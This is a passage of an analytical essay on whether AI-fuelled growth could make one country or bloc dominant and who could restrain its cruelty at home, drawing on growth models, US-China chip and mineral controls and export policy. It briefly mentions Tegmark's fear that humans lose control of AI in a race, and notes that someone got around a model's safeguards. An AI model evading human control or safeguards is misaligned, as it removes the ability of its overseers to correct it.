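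How much one should hope for a hegemon depends on how likely it is to be humane. Suppose each government has a 50% chance of being humane, independently of the others. Each person then has a 50% chance of living under a cruel government, whether one government rules everyone or four rule separately. With four, the chance that at least one is humane and might take in refugees is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, but the chance that at least one is cruel is the same. Defenders of world government argue that a humane single government could end cruelty everywhere, but a cruel one would rule everyone.

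The British and American cases give no reason to expect that foreigners would help restrain a dominant state's cruelty. Slaves in the British Empire gained their freedom through revolts and through voters whom politicians needed. The CIA's secret prison programme ended mainly because of reporters, legislators and judges. Foreign hosts' reluctance also helped, because the CIA was holding prisoners abroad to avoid those judges. A self-sufficient dictatorship would have no independent courts to avoid, so it could keep its prisons at home, where no foreign host could ask it to close them.

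## Whether one country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world

Britain and the United States rose to dominance partly through wars that ruined their rivals. A country with advanced AI might become dominant in peacetime, by growing so much faster than everyone else that no coalition could hurt it. It would not have to invade anyone or break a treaty, so other governments might never see an obvious moment to resist.

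Other countries might still offer refuge from such a hegemon and an example of a different way to govern, neither of which would exist under a single world government. But the hegemon would have little reason to fear defeat or the loss of trade.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. A ruler who wants to torture people at home needs a smaller lead, because he only has to be able to ignore pressure from other states.

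### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson of Forethought set out the economic argument, which he calls speculative, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same.

AI could change this by letting a country use its output to make more labour. Today a richer country can build more factories but not more workers. Once machines can do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its extra output on more machines, which would produce still more output, so growth would keep accelerating. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

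He illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies that start at 60 and 40, and let k be 1/6000.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Larger economy's growth rate |
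|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1% a year |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2% a year |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10% a year |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 100% a year |

The smaller economy nearly triples, but by year 99 its annual output is only about as much as the larger economy adds to its own in a week. An embargo by the smaller country would then do little harm unless it made something irreplaceable. Fifty years earlier, the same embargo would have cut the larger country off from a third of the world's output.

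The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so it must fail before then. Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth, with output doubling at least every couple of years. He thinks technology might eventually let factories and robots double in a few weeks.

### Trade and supply chains

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading and all the other countries pooled their economies, their output would start at 75 and America's at 25. With the same k, their output would run away in year 80 and America's in year 240. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

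He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already 25%, so it cannot grow eightfold, but if American output rose from one third of everyone else's combined output to eight thirds, the share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

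The threshold of one half also assumes that k is the same everywhere. An economy of 40 would outgrow one of 60 if its k were twice as high, because growth depends on both k and size. A country with much better AI might therefore pull ahead from a smaller base, and a large bloc with poor AI might not pull ahead.

Supply chains are a more practical obstacle. No country can make every essential product, and a country that suddenly cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what foreign suppliers know. Davidson supposes that a complete break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterwards. It would recover its lost output in about nineteen months if output doubled every year, or eleven days if it doubled every week. Davidson considers a gradual withdrawal from trade more plausible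 than a sudden break.

If the leading country withdrew gradually, foreigners would still have something to withhold, and they could in principle demand better treatment of prisoners in exchange for it. But their bargaining position would weaken each year. The leading country could also obtain terms that kept its lead growing by threatening to leave at once, which would hurt them at least as much.

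### Copying what the leader invents

Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious objection, because followers can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting techniques invented elsewhere. In the example above, the larger economy is growing at 10% a year by year 90 and the smaller at under 2%. If copying let the smaller economy match the larger one's growth from then on, it would keep its 14% share of output. If it grew faster than the larger one, it would start to catch up.

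It is very hard to stop rivals from copying technology. When the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, even a graph of its performance helped others reproduce it. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own models on its answers. Spies and hackers steal software, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works.

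The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Suppose American AI can design a better robot. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's advice to, say, German manufacturers. The first robots would come from German factories and build more robots in Germany. Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, even if the United States has a large lead in AI.

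To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales and enforce the ban. Davidson doubts that the United States would do so as things stand, because businesses would resist and many Americans would dislike making other democracies poorer. He thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do it, with obedient AI running the government and the economy.

The openness that makes a country pleasant to live in also lets its inventions spread abroad, while a government that tightly controls its companies, scientists and borders can keep them at home. A country that outgrows the rest of the world on its own is therefore more likely than average to treat its people harshly already. A group of democracies that shut out its rivals for security would be the exception.

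### Precedent and space

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might later split, with some members outgrowing the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises they could not later break. A shared belief in democracy might hold them together, and a single country's government could prevent part of the country from breaking away. He finds the last two answers the strongest. But shared beliefs can weaken, and a government that can prevent any part of the country from leaving is also well placed to oppress the people there.

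A lead could still be temporary, because once the leader had invented nearly everything that can be invented, its growth would slow and the others would catch up. Expanding into space might prevent them from catching up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could become vastly richer than any country confined to the earth. If it had 90% of world output when it began expanding, it might take 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share permanently.

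It is less clear that space would help a country become dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources in space, especially if other countries saw the danger and raced to claim their own. It would get more only if the first to arrive could shut out the rest. People under a cruel government could then no longer hope for rival countries to recover and restrain it.

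### RAND's model of growing and shrinking leads

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, offers a fuller model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). Sytsma uses the term for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own efforts. Sytsma's leader needs only a head start and strong enough feedback, whereas Davidson's must start with more than half of the world's output.

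The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they can run it on. Copying and competition tend to shrink each gap. But wide deployment produces experience that improves the AI, better AI gets deployed more widely, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

A simplified version shows how a small difference can decide the outcome. Suppose the technology gap and the deployment gap start equal, and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds a tenth of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year. If each adds three tenths instead, both grow by 10% a year, and the leader pulls away even though all its inventions eventually leak.

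A country cannot run more AI than its chips and power stations allow, so a hardware shortage slows the leader at first. But if the leader spends its higher income on data centres faster than the follower can, the shortage eventually protects its lead. The third way to pull away is for AI to improve AI directly, so that a lead in technology helps the leader extend it.

Nobody knows how strong these effects will be, so Sytsma drew values at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered head starts of three months to two years, with investment responding either quickly or slowly. Depending on these conditions, the gaps tended to close in 20–24% of runs, while 39–62% reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. In the rest, the gaps tended to widen, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. At a hundredfold gap, a leader that spent a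 tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. One number in the model sets whether a technology gap shrinks or widens by itself, and he drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is above zero, where the leader in his model always pulls away eventually. Most runs would therefore diverge even without the other effects. As expected, 96% of the hundredfold gaps involved AI that improved itself in this way.

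The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. Sytsma started from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after rivals had copied what they could. If he had assumed a tenth, the limit would have been about 0.21, and only about 41% of the range would have been above zero. The model shows that runaway leads are possible under many assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are.

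It also leaves out much that matters for outside restraint. It has only two blocs, no alliances and no explicit trade in goods, and it assumes that AI always does what its owners want.

Sytsma's tests of what a follower could do are more useful. Each one took a run that had ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times richer. A strong policy of denial, which slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, prevented the hundredfold gap in 92.8% of runs without self-improving AI but in only 11.5% of runs with it. Only about 80 of the runs lacked self-improving AI, while more than 1,900 had it, so the policy would have worked in about 15% of all the runs. A milder policy of discouraging other countries from using the leader's AI did much worse in both groups.

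Acting early helped more than acting forcefully. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that a policy that works when the leader is twice as rich may fail once the leader is five or ten times as rich. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, and governments have often taken longer than that to agree on a treaty.

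A follower would adopt such a policy to protect itself, and could do so only if the leader still needed something from it. If the policy worked, other states could still put pressure on the leader, which might later help the leader's victims. But the policy would not reward the leader for treating its people better.

### Wealth and power over others

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself imply the power to coerce. Whether wealth turns into political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and governments' choices. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear missiles. Lagging countries might also sabotage or attack the leader before it got too far ahead, a possibility Davidson deliberately sets aside.

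In a LessWrong essay on AI and decisive strategic advantage, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that even a very large lead would let the United States impose its values on China. He points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently resisted attempts at contact.

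These examples show the difficulty of imposing one's will at an acceptable moral cost. India could quickly conquer North Sentinel if it did not care what happened to the islanders. The examples are therefore good evidence that a humane hegemon would struggle to reform cruel governments abroad, but only weak evidence that a ruthless one would struggle to get its way.

A weaker country's victory over a hegemon's army is little evidence that it could restrain the hegemon's conduct at home. Vietnam, for example, could defeat an American army on its own soil but had no means of making the United States close a prison in Ohio.

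### The gap between the United States and China

The United States leads in AI, but unevenly. US companies were ahead on almost every measure of general ability, according to *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025). Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. But China trains nearly half of the world's best AI researchers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, judged in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that China was several years behind in making the most advanced chips in quantity.

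The gap between Chinese and American AI is smaller in models than in chips. As of December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. An early sign came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Davidson cites it as an example of technological diffusion, because DeepSeek copied American training techniques and improved on them. Sytsma cautions in his newsletter summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that more efficient models do not necessarily close the gaps in deployment and hardware.

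The political scientist Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects a lasting contest between two unequal AI powers, the United States and China. His essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the race has no single finish line because the two countries are following different paths. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including those to invent AI, to use it in the armed forces and in the economy, and to supply it to other countries. A country could win the race to invent AI and lose the others. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, and that even many optimists about AI increasingly doubt a sudden takeoff.

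Recent evidence makes it harder to dismiss a takeoff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the same month that AI was substantially speeding up work on the company's next models, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. His account is an insider's judgement, not an independent measurement.

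Even if Amodei is right, a speed-up at one American company does not show that the United States is pulling away from China, because Chinese companies may be speeding up too. The American lead widens only if Chinese companies gain less from their own AI and from copying than American companies gain from their AI. Segal warns that if advanced AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs enormous amounts of power, chips and money, middling AI powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up. China has much more of all three than they do, which makes Kahl's contest of two powers more likely than a single hegemon for the next few years. The longer-term outcome is much harder to predict.

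Amodei warns that even if several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People without powerful AI of their own would find such a government very hard to overthrow.

### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own supplies, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The entente would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its worst enemies would eventually be isolated and accept the same bargain. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

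He meant the coalition to act as an external check. He wanted democracies to set the terms partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Besides force and trade, he suggested giving people there AI services that their governments could not block, including expert advice on how to undermine a dictator. This would be a much stronger version of the foreign broadcasts that North Korea tries to keep out.

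By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about the alternatives. He wrote that the country ahead in AI might gain a runaway advantage, and that a dominant democratic coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But he also warned that democratic governments might use AI against their own people, because it lets a few officials do what once required the cooperation of many. He called for absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and for close oversight of autonomous weapons. He also wanted an international taboo against the worst abuses of AI, and argued that some large-scale surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity.

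The coalition's bargain would not by itself protect prisoners. Amodei asks hostile governments to give up competing with democracies in return for AI's benefits. A dictator could accept that, stop building rival AI and continue torturing prisoners. In the condition set out earlier, the lost benefits count towards L only if he can get them by ending the cruelty. The coalition would have to explicitly require humane treatment in exchange for the benefits, and keep requiring it when the dictator offered minerals or military bases instead.

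Keeping chips from an autocracy also gives it a strong reason to make its own. If it succeeds, the coalition can no longer use chips to bargain for prisoners.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the proposal in the month it appeared. In *The Hopium Wars* he argued that if the West races to build AI that matches people at every mental task, China will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because companies are closer to building such AI than to controlling it, and both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks the result would more probably be an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother. He proposes instead that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, allow AI tools that people can control, and forbid anything more powerful until its makers can show it is safe.

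Tegmark doubts that any human government would still be in charge at the end of the race, in which case it would hardly matter whether the coalition would have been kind. If he is wrong, the coalition might win and keep control of its AI, and he doesn't say who would then restrain it. His plan would also leave surveillance and police robots available to dictators, since these are tools that people can control.

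### Who would restrain the leading member

The members of a victorious coalition would have unequal power. The United States now accounts for nearly half of the output of the bloc it could form with its allies, and its lead in AI could take its share past half. Davidson's objection about precedent then applies, since the largest member could go on to outgrow its allies once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world.

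Trade within a coalition would keep its leader from outgrowing the other members for as long as the leader shared its technology and still needed theirs. European and Asian allies make some things that no American company can yet replace, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips. If these allies wanted guarantees about how the leader would treat people under its control, they would do best to ask now. They could demand, for example, that independent inspectors visit its prisons, or that no single government control all of the coalition's most powerful AI.

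Dozens of governments helped the CIA with its secret prisons, which is a discouraging precedent for expecting allies to restrain the leader. Allies that depend on the leader for defence, medicine and economic growth would have even more to lose by complaining. The rules of Amodei's coalition would also apply mostly to countries that wanted to join, and his essays describe no way for the other members to punish or expel the founder.

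He relies mainly on restraints inside each democracy, such as laws, possibly a constitutional amendment, and oversight of the military by other branches of government. These are probably the best protection available. But Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a small group of officials and AI developers, and so erode the democracy it was meant to protect.

The most powerful member might be a company. Davidson calculates that if a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of equipment that could double itself every month, after nine months it would own $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's total of about $400 trillion. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because the company's government would have strong reasons to step in. Amodei also lists AI companies, implicitly including his own, among those that might misuse AI to gain power, though he ranks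 them below governments.

If the leading member turned cruel, its former partners might still take in people who escaped, if they dared. Countries that relied on a hegemon for medicine and defence might hand fugitives back, as Gibbon said the dependent kings on Rome's frontier would.

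## Chips and minerals: what the American and Chinese blocs still need from each other

Outsiders still have bargaining power they would lose if one bloc outgrew the rest. The United States and its allies make the chips and machines that China's AI companies most want. China refines most of the rare metals that go into electronics, electric motors and missiles. Each bloc could therefore hurt the other badly by refusing to sell. Both have repeatedly blocked sales since 2022, but almost never to help people the other government was persecuting.

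### Who controls each step

American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI, and two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, supply much of the software used to lay out chips. China also has capable designers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei and Cambricon, to make up 90% of domestic sales. That forecast is weak evidence of their quality, because both governments restrict the foreign competition.

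The next step is lithography, which prints circuits on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*. China has begun to produce an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) puts the Langdao Silex source three to five years from mass production.

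For *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed South Korean specialists who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One suspects that Chinese firms publicise prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. The specialists may be too sceptical, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a secret laboratory in Shenzhen build a complete prototype, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

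Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. It has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, but the United States will still have only about 28% of leading-edge manufacturing by 2032, according to CFR's article. Japan makes roughly 90% of all photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used to pattern circuits) and fluorinated polyimides, both of which are essential materials. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slow and ruins more chips.

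An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed it data quickly. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet produced this memory in volume. Huawei sells processors that contain it but does not name a supplier.

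China's strength is in minerals. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. War can also interrupt supplies. Chipmakers need helium from Qatar, and Iran's attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted shipments.

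China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and makes most of the world's lithium batteries. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the United States imported about 80% of its power transformers, many of them from friendly countries such as South Korea and Mexico.

Neither bloc is self-sufficient. The American bloc can make nearly everything except refined minerals, though the United States alone could not make enough advanced chips. China lacks EUV machines and the best memory. But a police state does not need the best chips, since facial-recognition cameras and software that searches private messages run well on chips China already makes. An embargo on advanced chips could therefore keep China's AI companies behind their American rivals while leaving its police almost unaffected.

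### How a hub becomes a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how governments use trade networks to coerce others. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). *Sovereign by necessity?* summarises their examples as the internet and the messages that banks send each other about payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury searched records from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries those messages. In 2012 SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks.

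Both effects could in principle help prisoners. Watching a hub makes outsiders more likely to learn of cruelty, and closing it lets them punish the ruler. But each use encourages the target to find another supplier. Even the possibility that the United States could deny others its GPS signal led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation satellites, although most of the European countries were American allies.

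Threatening to cut off supplies can quickly erode a government's leverage. Suppose a country replaces 5% of its remaining dependence on foreign supplies each year when nobody threatens to cut them off, and 20% once somebody does. After ten years, it keeps 60% of its original dependence in the first case (0.95^10) and 11% in the second (0.8^10). A government that has spent a decade using its chokepoints in tariff disputes would have little leverage left to bargain for the release of prisoners.

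Real countries often take longer to escape their dependence on a supplier. In 2010 China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat's captain. Japan financed an Australian mining company, and over the next decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. The United States fared worse. Rare-earth prices soared after 2010 and then collapsed, and in 2015 the owner of the country's only large rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California, went bankrupt. A supplier can therefore protect its leverage by relaxing its controls before the alternatives become profitable.

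### Four years of controls and truces

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own chipmaking equipment the following year. China answered with controls on minerals. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe, as Ganglani recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026). That October China announced controls on five more, and on goods that foreigners make with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with its chip technology.

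Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce within weeks. Trump lowered tariffs, and Xi agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying American soybeans and pause the October controls. The April licences stayed in force. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it also extended the suspension of separate mineral controls aimed at the United States, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) had noted that a suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to come back into force.

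Both sides are still adding restrictions. In June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export control list and restricted 46 from selling to its government, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). Trump's administration released a new rule on chips on 16 November, two days before he arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi. The two leaders were warm towards each other but settled little, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

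The American rule was a response to two ways around the controls, smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving them. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 processors. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

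Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users. This is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and it could help foreigners discover who is running a surveillance system. But the threshold depends on where the customer's parent company is based and how much computing the customer buys, so the rule treats a Chinese firm that forecasts rainfall the same as one that tracks dissidents. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), gave national security as the rule's purpose.

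Chinese companies can also gain some American capability without the chips, through distillation. Engineers put huge numbers of questions to a strong model and train their own on its answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people close to the Chinese developers who thought it was only one of several. If the official is right, withholding chips puts less pressure on China than the quality of the chips suggests.

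### The surveillance companies of 2019

These bargains concerned tariffs, soybeans, drugs and access to technology. But at least one American export control was explicitly about a government's treatment of its own people. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, in north-western China, and to eight Chinese technology companies, citing mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. By then China had put perhaps a million or more people in camps.

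Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, was the largest of the eight companies. It used up stocks of foreign parts, found replacements, and increased its revenue from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 81.4 billion in 2021. SenseTime, which sells facial recognition software, raised more than $700 million on the Hong Kong stock market in December 2021, weeks after the US Treasury had barred Americans from investing in the company.

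Two months after the 2019 restrictions, Xinjiang's governor announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Some camps closed, and foreign pressure may have contributed. However, the export restrictions were a small part of the outcry, and newspapers had also just published leaked documents about the camps. But many detainees went to ordinary prisons. Official figures that Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 show more than 540,000 prosecutions in Xinjiang since 2017.

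In 2021 the US Congress went further and banned imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that no forced labour went into them. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found that some solar companies responded by keeping one supply chain free of Xinjiang materials for American buyers, while continuing to use those materials in products for everyone else. Workers in Xinjiang could therefore still be making the same products for other markets.

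More discouragingly, the United States lifted one of its human rights restrictions in November 2023 in return for Chinese help against fentanyl. It had imposed the restriction in 2020 on exports to a Chinese police institute of forensic science, citing abuses in Xinjiang. China learned that it could remove a penalty for persecution by offering help on another issue, though American overdose deaths were a serious matter and the restriction was probably achieving little.

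Export restrictions can work when the target can get them lifted by changing its conduct. In February 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment had helped Egypt's government censor the internet and spy on critics. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries and had left many of them by October, when the department lifted the restriction. Sandvine depended on American technology, whereas a great power's police have other suppliers, and no American official offered the Xinjiang police a comparable bargain.

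### Buyers who choose to do without

China's response to Nvidia's H200 suggests that chip embargoes are becoming less effective. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of this processor to China, which is powerful but not Nvidia's newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese AI companies wanted it, but their government held them back. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Beijing began to let companies request a limited number if they explained why they needed them. The total might be under 200,000 because officials wanted to protect the domestic chip industry (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*).

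The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company may buy have to stay outside the mainland. China's leaders have accepted slower progress in AI now to depend less on the United States later. A threat to withhold H200s would therefore have done little to help prisoners or anyone else.

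The United States is also trying to produce its own rare earths and magnets, with mixed results. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now runs the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its main product. The guarantee makes another bankruptcy less likely if China floods the market. The United States mined about 12% of the world's rare earths in 2024, but MP Materials sent much of its ore to China for refining until spring 2025. The company's next large magnet factory is not due to open until 2028, and the ore at Mountain Pass contains little dysprosium or terbium.

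Washington has also organised a coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain from minerals to finished AI systems. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that it had more than 20 supporters by June 2026, with Germany and the Netherlands among the newest. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose monarchs jail their critics, joined in January 2026. The coalition evidently selects members for what they can supply, regardless of how they treat their people. If it succeeds, the American bloc will need less from China and have less reason to offend its own cruel members.

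### Could suppliers restrain their own bloc's leader?

If the United States turned cruel at home, its suppliers would seem to have plenty of leverage. Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Japanese materials are hard to replace, and several of these suppliers are democracies whose voters might object to torture. Segal notes that middle powers hope an advantage in one part of the supply chain will make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing.

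One difficulty is that the United States controls parts of its allies' products. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign goods that contain American technology, and the November chip rule applies to American chips even after a foreign company has built them into its own equipment.

An embargo by these suppliers would also take time to hurt. If a chip lasts five years and a country has bought the same number every month, losing all new supplies would reduce its stock by only about 1.7% in the first month. The loss would be more serious for a country whose purchases were growing fast, as American ones are, but a determined government would still have time to retaliate. The suppliers would also have to act together, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already owns for some time after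 ASML stopped selling new ones.

The larger problem is whether governments that could withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from the United States would want to. Some Taiwanese politicians call the chip industry a "silicon shield", because China needs the chips and the United States has a reason to keep China from seizing the factories. A government that relies on American protection from invasion would take a great risk by withholding chips from the United States over its treatment of prisoners. The Netherlands and Japan have used their control over chipmaking equipment against China, but under American pressure.

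Japan has also used its position against South Korea, tightening controls in July 2019 on exports of photoresists, fluorinated polyimides and hydrogen fluoride to Korean chipmakers. It cited security, but most observers saw retaliation for Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War. Korea developed some of its own supplies, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Middle powers will evidently use a chokepoint when they care enough, and in this case doing so put pressure on a country whose courts had sided with victims of forced labour.

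### The American shutdown of June 2026

Allies also depend on American models, and the United States can withdraw these much faster than anyone can withhold a machine. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on the more specialised model, and the more widely used one became available abroad again on 1 July.

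Officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, not because of a quarrel with allies. But France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. An ally that wanted to protest about American prisons would have to consider that a similar letter could stop work in its banks and ministries the same day, while its own embargo on chip machines would take much longer to do damage. Segal adds that AI companies might cut off a weaker country in a dispute over taxes or online content.

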